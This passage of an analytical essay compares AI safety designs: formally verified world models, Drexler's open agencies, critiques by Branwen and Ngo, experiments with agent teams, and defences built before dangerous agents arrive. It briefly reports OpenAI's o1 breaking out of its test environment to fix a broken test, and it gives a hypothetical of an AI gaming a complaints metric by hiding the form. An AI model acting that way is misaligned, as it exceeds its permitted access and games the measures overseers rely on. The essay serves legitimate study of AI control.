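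Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that good world models are possible. The AI systems that people fear most can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires predicting the world well. So if AI is dangerous enough to need a gatekeeper, an accurate world model must be possible. The weakness of this argument is that the AI system's predictions may be inside a network that nobody can read, while the gatekeeper needs a model that people can check.

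### Putting harm into symbols

The specification has its own difficulties, even when the world model is perfect. In an appendix, the 2024 paper offers a definition of harm. Let u(o) be the value of the actual outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, d the value of a normal or expected outcome, and u(o′) the value of what would have happened if the system had acted differently. The action caused harm if

u(o) < d and u(o) < u(o′).

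Suppose the charity's drug cures a patient but causes a week of nausea, an outcome worth 0.8. A gentler drug would have cured the patient without nausea, which is worth 0.9. If the normal outcome, d, is full health, worth 1, giving the first drug was harmful. If d is the patient's condition without treatment, worth 0.4, it did no harm. Both choices of d are defensible, and the mathematics doesn't determine which is right. The paper calls the definition a starting point and says that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

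A simpler measure of harm, such as the number of complaints the charity receives, may fail when an AI system plans to minimise it. People who are harmed usually complain, but the system might reduce complaints by making the complaints form harder to find. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The co-author answers that engineers can list the conditions a particular system must never enter, such as a reactor temperature above 120°C, without defining harm in general. They can state separately what the system should achieve, and use AI systems to look for gaps in the rules. This approach suits the narrow applications the co-author recommends, but it helps less with the catastrophes davidad wanted to prevent in 2022, because nobody can list every condition that would count as a catastrophe.

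People also need to know that a proof applies to the machine they are using. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily tell whether a DNA synthesiser matches the design in its proof, and that a chatbot's user can't inspect the computer running it. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continual physical inspections. The co-author suggests cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help link a proof to a device, but the buyer would have to trust the hardware's maker. In 2026 Ammann still listed this among the programme's open problems.

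### Proofs written by AI

In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Tegmark's collaborator Steve Omohundro said he expected AI systems to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, which he believed would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. Anthropic's AI agents have since written a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as Martin and colleagues describe.

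This is evidence that AI systems can write the proofs, which is one part of davidad's plan. As recently as early 2025, the co-author cited a rise from 26% to 63% on a test of much shorter proofs as a sign of rapid progress.

Machine-checkable proofs also weaken some theoretical objections. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, which implies that no known method solves every case quickly. But a solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check once found. Omohundro added that engineers don't have to verify every possible program, because they can design their own programs to be easy to verify.

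Proving mathematical theorems does not test the world model, because theorems don't describe the physical world. Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, is true whatever happens to the seals in the charity's reactor. To establish that at most 0.3% of the reactor's batches fail, somebody has to test the seals, however many agents are writing proofs.

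Mathematics hardly tests the specification either. People have agreed on what Fermat's theorem means for more than three centuries. A theorem with a longer statement, such as the classification of finite simple groups, is a slightly better test. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification covers 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, so anyone who formalises it must make sure that the formal definitions match the usual ones. But mathematicians already have those definitions and don't need to negotiate them with anyone.

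Translation mistakes are also easier to notice in mathematics. If agents mistranslate one step of a long argument, the later steps that rely on it will often fail. The 2024 paper proposed treating a translated statement as correct if an AI system could prove it and it helped to prove other statements. Safety rules can't be checked this way. Suppose the charity wants to keep vapour out of the packing hall at all times, but an AI system writes a rule that applies only while the reactor is running. The policy can then let vapour in during cleaning, and the proof will still be correct.

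Such mistakes were common in the research that Dantas reviewed. On one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning of ordinary instructions only 25% to 34% of the time when translating them into a formal planning language. Newer models may well do better, but people would still need a way to find the remaining errors. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will mainly have to check the specifications and assumptions, and ARIA is funding tools to help them.

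Even the verifier faces problems that don't arise in formalising known mathematics. Mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so anyone who formalises it knows that a proof exists. Nobody knows in advance whether a neural network that controls a power grid will always keep the grid stable, so there may be no proof to find. Ammann thinks a direct proof may be out of reach for such networks, and hopes that AI systems can instead find certificates like the reactor's formula.

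Software is harder to verify than a theorem but easier than a power grid, because engineers designed the programming language and the processor and can describe both far more accurately than an epidemic or a town. They can also often take the specification from what the existing program is supposed to do. This makes cybersecurity a sensible place for ARIA to use the new ability to write proofs. The proofs still depend on the hardware behaving as the model assumes, and attacks like Rowhammer show that it may not.

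## Can these designs compete with unitary agents?

Critics, boards and proof checkers take time and money, and a rival could save both by giving the whole job to one agent. Drexler argued in 2019 that the rival would gain very little by doing so.

### Why Drexler expected little demand for agents

In chapter 12, Drexler answers two arguments that somebody was bound to build a unitary agent. The first is that AI that improves itself might turn into one, and he replies that people can automate AI research piece by piece. The second is that the agent might be so valuable that nobody could resist building it. He replies that people value AI systems for the jobs they do, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single job needs every ability. He expected curiosity and old ambitions to keep some researchers working on agents, but thought the stronger pressures of war, business and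 human welfare did not require them. He also thought agents would take conceptual breakthroughs, while services would grow out of ordinary development. General-purpose models have since weakened that last point a good deal.

In Chapter 27, Drexler accepts that people will hand tactical decisions to AI systems where speed gives an advantage, as in missile defence and financial trading. But strategic decisions have higher stakes and less obvious criteria, and people usually have more time for them. His example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades but which allows very rapid retaliation. People can deliberate slowly and still respond quickly if they choose the response in advance. The charity's board could likewise approve a rule that stops a patient's treatment, without a meeting, as soon as a liver test passes some limit.

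Drexler suggests that if something unforeseen happens, a leader can quickly choose from a list of good options by gut feeling. He expects events that demand a faster and larger change of strategy to be rare. That is plausible for a charity's deworming drug programme, which has no intelligent opponent, but less so in a conflict, where an opponent will look for situations that nobody planned for.

Drexler also predicts that leaders will keep their authority, since giving it up would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. He makes an exception for leaders who lose the trust of more powerful people. This exception could matter in business, where shareholders can replace a chief executive and may care more about returns than who makes decisions.

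### Branwen's case for agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues against relying on "tool AI", which gives people information and leaves every action to them. Part of the argument is economic. Let h be the share of the total time that human decisions take up, and suppose AI makes everything else s times faster. The whole process then becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

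times faster, which is always less than 1/h. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can more than double its speed.

The same formula shows when a project can have a human board without falling far behind its rivals. Suppose the charity's 72 months consist of 40 months of research, 26 months of trials in people and 6 months of waiting for the board. (All these figures are invented.) AI cuts the research twentyfold, to 2 months, but can't speed up the trials. The programme now takes 34 months, and a rival without a board takes 28, about 18% less. With the same speedup, a software company with 40 months of work and 6 months of decisions, but no trials, would take 8 months with a board and 2 without one.

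Waiting for human decisions is therefore a small handicap when physical work sets the pace, but a large one in software, including much AI research. In chapter 24, Drexler proposed that people guide and monitor basic AI research from outside, without taking part in each step. This removes most of the delay, but it would also leave people with the least direct control over the field where progress could be fastest.

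Branwen argues that human involvement slows a system down and eventually makes its results worse too. In "advanced chess", each player works with a chess program. In the late 1990s grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions, and still contributed a lot by choosing well. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, were deciding more and more games. People now contribute mainly by preparing the program's opening moves.

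Chess is a hard case for Drexler, but it is unusual because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. The charity's board has to weigh a cheaper drug against a more effective one, and skill alone doesn't settle that choice. The chess players' experience is more relevant to the board's technical decisions, such as which compound to test first.

Branwen also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to look at next. Suppose the worm tablet could come in 64 strengths, the strongest is known to work, and the charity wants the weakest that works. Chemists who must list all their tests in advance need 63 to be certain. An agent that sees each result before choosing the next test can start in the middle, rule out half of the remaining strengths each time, and finish in 6 tests.

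Branwen adds that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool. This is a good argument against pure tools, but Drexler never restricted AI to giving advice. His services include agents with bounded tasks, and an executor in an open agency could run the six tests within its ninety days. The argument is also about an agent's capability, whereas the case for a board rests on the risk that the agent might do something nobody wanted.

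One blogger who broadly accepted Drexler's view applied this distinction to trading. People and AI systems could work out the strategy together, then deploy a program that reacts to price patterns without any wider goal. Branwen had written that investors want "a money pump spitting cash", not excellent advice about stocks. The blogger would not trust an AI system to choose the scheme, because it might pick one that would collapse like Bernie Madoff's fraud, but admitted that a less experienced investor would probably take the risk. A commenter on Drexler's 2023 review similarly argued that even if services can do all the productive work in an economy, someone who simply wants more money will pay a great deal for an agent that earns it unsupervised.

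### Ngo's dilemma

Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019) accepts more of the report than Branwen's argument would allow. Ngo thought AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AI system. But he objected that powerful services are hard to make safe, and that people will struggle to combine weak ones into anything that can compete with a unified agent. His objection is mainly about how much competitiveness the safer arrangement gives up, whereas Soares's dilemma was about whether services could contain real intelligence at all.

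Ngo doubted that every complex task divides into parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and it kept changing as he wrote, so he couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He allowed that a general AI system might have modules, but he expected a system that works out its own internal structure in training to outcompete one whose modules have jobs that people can specify, or even understand.

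He also predicted that if many services needed the same abilities, developers would find it more efficient to merge the services. General-purpose models have largely proved him right. Drexler's later designs allow for this by giving one model many roles, but they still depend on people dividing the task sensibly.

Ngo argued that even a successful system of services might turn into an agent. Once a chief executive can't improve on the strategy that one AI system suggests or the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It might then merge the systems and tell the result to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. That view is hard to reconcile with chapter 27, unless the executive contributes something besides better decisions, such as being accountable for them.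 Regulators or shareholders would have to insist on that accountability.

### Slow decisions, and Drexler's concession

A commenter on the open agency post in 2023 thought a safe AI system had to be able to defeat dangerous ones, and that an open agency might decide too slowly to do so. The commenter also doubted an open agency would be fast or cheap enough for ordinary business. Another commenter estimated that asking many models the same question would take 10 to 20 times the computing power, and expected companies to pay for that when a misbehaving AI system could bankrupt them.

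The dispute continued in the comments on Drexler's review of his report later that year. One commenter argued that in war a single agent can act on observations faster and, because it holds the whole picture in one place, respond coherently on every front. Another pointed out that a country might feel it had to automate at least as much as its rivals, which in the end means automating everything. An opponent of this view replied that the military tests what it buys and would reject a self-modifying system, because the delivered version might differ from the one that passed. That objection doesn't rule out fast agents, since an agent can be fast without modifying itself.

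In the review, Drexler conceded that somebody would probably build general agents anyway. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer than agencies, and he listed bad reasons for building them, including institutional inertia and "bragging rights".

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives a simpler reason. AI companies try to make their systems act on their own because it makes business sense and their customers want it. Drexler could answer that a customer who wants software to work unattended for a day is asking for a bounded service, not a system with lasting goals. But the supplement also argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, and mentions OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If training does have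 this effect, customers may get systems that are more agentic than they asked for.

### Teams compared with single agents

By 2025 researchers could test part of this dispute by giving the same work to one AI agent and to a team of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, giving every arrangement the same tools, instructions and computing budget. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) made a similar comparison for customer service, with another AI model playing the customer.

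| Task | Arrangement | Result compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis, which divides into separate parts | A central agent coordinates the others | 80.8% better |
| Searching the web | Agents exchange messages as equals | 9.2% better |
| Planning in a game, where each step depends on earlier ones | All four kinds of team | 39% to 70% worse |
| Customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company | A central agent coordinates two others | 28 percentage points worse on average |

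The first three results are relative changes, so a success rate that rises from 20% to 36% counts as a gain of about 80%. These results fit Ngo's argument well. Using teams improved performance when the work had separable parts, and reduced it when an agent had to keep the whole problem in mind. Teams were also less suited to tasks that needed many tools.

Kim, Gu and colleagues attribute the losses to teams having to compress what they know into messages, whereas a single agent keeps its entire history in one place. This is awkward for Drexler because several of his conditions for preventing collusion restrict information in the same way. A critic that sees only part of the plan, or a worker that starts without memory, is harder to corrupt but may do worse work.

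Central coordination limited the damage from mistakes. When agents worked independently and nobody checked their results, the team amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a central agent checked the work first. This supports Drexler's preference for evaluating work before anyone uses it, although the team still amplified errors substantially with the check in place.

A more worrying finding for him is that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. If this holds generally, dividing the work will become less attractive as models improve. But Yang and Shi point out that the statistical effect behind this threshold disappears under a stricter test, and that the researchers who found the threshold offered it only as a practical rule.

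Yang and Shi ran about 7,950 simulated conversations to see whether the rule applied to customer service. In 13 comparisons that passed their basic checks, the team of agents did worse than the single agent 12 times and tied once. In two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Yang and Shi could not tell whether teams did worse as the models got better, because the results varied too much between models and tasks.

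These results may understate how well teams can perform. The central agent wrote its orders without seeing the tools' technical descriptions, and the agent that received them deviated from about three quarters of the orders to change the database. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not run the full experiment with it. In the tied case, the team led by 10 points when a different model played the customer. All six models were also fairly small or cheap, and one ran on a laptop.

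The team struggled partly because its budget was limited. Without a limit, it at best matched the single agent, while writing 5.5 times as many tokens. Kim, Gu and colleagues also cite a figure of 15 times from Anthropic, but Anthropic was comparing its agent teams with ordinary chats, not with single agents on the same task.

People's willingness to pay this much more for a team depends on what else the project costs. Suppose a single agent would cost the charity $200,000 over the whole drug programme and a team would cost 5.5 times as much. The extra $900,000 is 2.25% of the $40 million budget, and preventing one bad trial could easily be worth more. For an airline that handles a million calls at 10 cents each, a team would raise the bill from $100,000 to $550,000 for the same quality of service. The airline would probably choose the single agent, and Drexler would have little reason to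 object, since he recommended agencies for large, consequential projects.

These experiments also don't test the kind of agent that Drexler feared. The single agent in an airline's call centre has a narrow job, a written policy and a limit on how many steps it can take, so it is much closer to one of his services than to a system with plans for the world. The comparisons measure the disadvantages of dividing up a task, which are only some of the disadvantages of an open agency.

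### Is an agent team an open agency?

Yang and Shi describe their customer-service team in enough detail to compare it with Drexler's model.

| Open agency | Yang and Shi's team | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Different systems propose and execute | The orchestrator plans and talks to the customer, and only the database agent can use the tools | Yes |
| Independent critics evaluate proposals | A policy advisor quotes the relevant rules, but only when the orchestrator asks, and it can't block anything | Weak |
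| Tasks are bounded | A conversation has at most 200 steps, and each order to change the database allows one action | Yes |
| People choose among several plans | The orchestrator drafts one response at a time and makes the final decision | No |
| Monitors check what happened | Software records whether each change matched the order, but does not stop a mismatch | Partly |

So the team divides the work, but lacks most of the checks that are supposed to make an open agency safe. Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the airline's policy forbids. The orchestrator can approve it without consulting the advisor, and the database agent then has to carry out the order. In the ordinary version of this job the customer is a person, but they want the refund, so they can hardly decide for the airline.

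The team did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, which was the main benefit expected of it, and it failed more often by running out of budget or doing nothing. Yang and Shi also designed a version in which the advisor can veto orders and messages, but did not test it. Other research they cite found that adding a checker made agents 6 to 12 points more reliable on the airline tasks, so the veto might have improved reliability enough to offset some of its cost.

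Commercial teams match the model in other ways. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people setting the strategy while Claude carries out the work, which is close to what Drexler predicted in chapter 27. A lead agent that divides up the work, as in the coding teams Osmani describes, also makes many of the smaller decisions about how to do it. People really choose the strategy only if they see alternatives early enough to reject one, and a team can work very well without offering them any.

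Today's agent teams are therefore weak evidence that open agencies will be competitive. They show that developers find roles and delegation useful for some jobs. But a hurried developer is most likely to leave out the independent critics, competing plans and human choice that an open agency also includes.

### Building defences first

Even if most companies use open agencies, one careless developer could build a dangerous agent. Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2022 when he asked Drexler what anyone could do with relatively weak AI systems to prevent stronger ones from destroying the world six months later.

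Drexler replied that systems that are weak in this sense could still be excellent at bounded tasks such as engineering, strategic planning and mock attacks. He would use them to build defences before the dangerous agents arrive. The defenders would move first, could gather far more resources, and could limit what a later attacker could obtain. The stronger systems could then make any plans, "but with limited effect".

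Drexler had sketched these defences in chapter 32 of the 2019 report.

1. Some AI systems invent attacks while others design defences against them. The simulations make unrealistically generous assumptions about what attacks can do, and the designers may give the defence as many resources as it needs.
2. People build the successful defences with a wide margin of safety, before they need them.
3. Surveillance establishes the most that an untrusted party could physically do.
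4. Security services stop threats, using the mildest restrictions that work.

The plan relies on chapter 31's distinction between being superintelligent and being able to dominate the world, which requires abilities far greater than everyone else's combined. If defenders have similar abilities and many more factories, sensors and computers, an attacker can't dominate through intelligence alone. Drexler adds that mathematically verified operating systems already exist, so a more intelligent attacker would not necessarily be able to hack every computer.

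Drexler preferred this to building one benevolent agent to run the world. He argued that nobody could define human values in a way that most people would accept, or build a system that everyone would trust with so much power, and that other powerful actors would try to stop the attempt. In chapter 29 he adds that strong defences matter because some future AI systems might deserve moral treatment as persons, and a secure world could let them live under ordinary laws instead of enslaving them or forbidding their existence.

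But a worldwide security system could provoke opposition too. Countries often treat one another's defences as threats, particularly when the same weapons can be used to attack. To avoid this, Drexler wants defences that are impartial and can't serve as weapons. Structured transparency might make the surveillance easier to accept. He calls his account an abstract sketch, "not a map of a road or a destination", and leaves open how powerful countries' interests would align well enough for them to build the system.

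### How much time would the defenders have?

The defences help only if people finish them before somebody builds an agent that can defeat them. Suppose designing them would take people 24 months and building them another 36. If AI made the design work 20 times faster, it would take a little over a month, but the whole project would still take about 37 months, so a six-month lead would be far too short. Drexler told Yudkowsky that people could develop and deploy some extremely capable technologies quite rapidly. For these defences, that would require building the factories quickly as well as producing the designs quickly.

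Other commenters in the 2022 exchange doubted this for different reasons. One agreed that bounded systems could do enough, but thought that careful researchers would need at least 100 times the resources going into general AI systems to get there first. Another, responding to Yudkowsky's hopes for nanotechnology, said that even a superintelligent system could not skip the experiments, and that the work would need many intermediate steps and a lot of robotic labour. That objection also applies to Drexler's physical defences. The same requirements would slow down an attacker who needed new technology, but not one who could do enough damage with existing computers or laboratories.

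In chapter 29, Drexler expected superintelligent services to arrive before superintelligent agents, so people would have lead time and expert help before the agents appeared. General-purpose models make this gap less likely to arise by itself. If one model can do all the defensive planning, somebody may be able to turn it into an agent by giving it a broad goal, a memory and access to tools. A long gap would then depend on developers choosing not to do that, or on others stopping them. The blogger who wrote about trading guessed that the gap would last between a few months and a decade if the leading developers were reasonably responsible.

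Yudkowsky's own preferred plan requires less of other people. A single system that thinks only about its engineering problem would develop advanced nanotechnology, which would be used only to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He still thought the plan would probably fail.

A third answer is Davidad's Open Agency Architecture, which he designed to end the period of acute risk. Each of the three answers requires something different from the rest of the world.

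| Answer | Lead time it assumes | Cooperation it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: one system for one decisive engineering task | Long enough to build the system and finish the task before a rival builds a dangerous agent | Little from rivals, but the team must keep control of its system |
| Drexler: defences first | Long enough to design, build and deploy physical defences | Enough agreement among powerful countries to accept surveillance and security services |
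| Davidad: a formally checked system | Years of work on the model, rules and checker, with AI already close to human level | A consortium, a pause by the leading developers, and international control of computing power |

Davidad's plan explicitly relies on cooperation. If the major laboratories stop developing larger models, as Kolly and Segerie thought they would have to, the pause creates the lead time. This is more dependable than hoping that services arrive long before agents, but only if the laboratories and their governments agree to it. In 2026, Nora Ammann judged that such agreement had become less likely. If she is right, the whole plan is less likely to work, however good the proofs become.

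Some of Drexler's defences need less cooperation than others. Surveillance of every large laboratory would take a treaty, but a hospital or an electricity company can replace vulnerable software with a verified version without asking its rivals. Distributing software also takes much less time than building physical defences. This gives ARIA's new work on cybersecurity an advantage over davidad's original plan, since each finished component is useful even if no consortium forms. But the work protects people only from attacks on computers, and wouldn't stop an agent from persuading somebody to make a biological virus.
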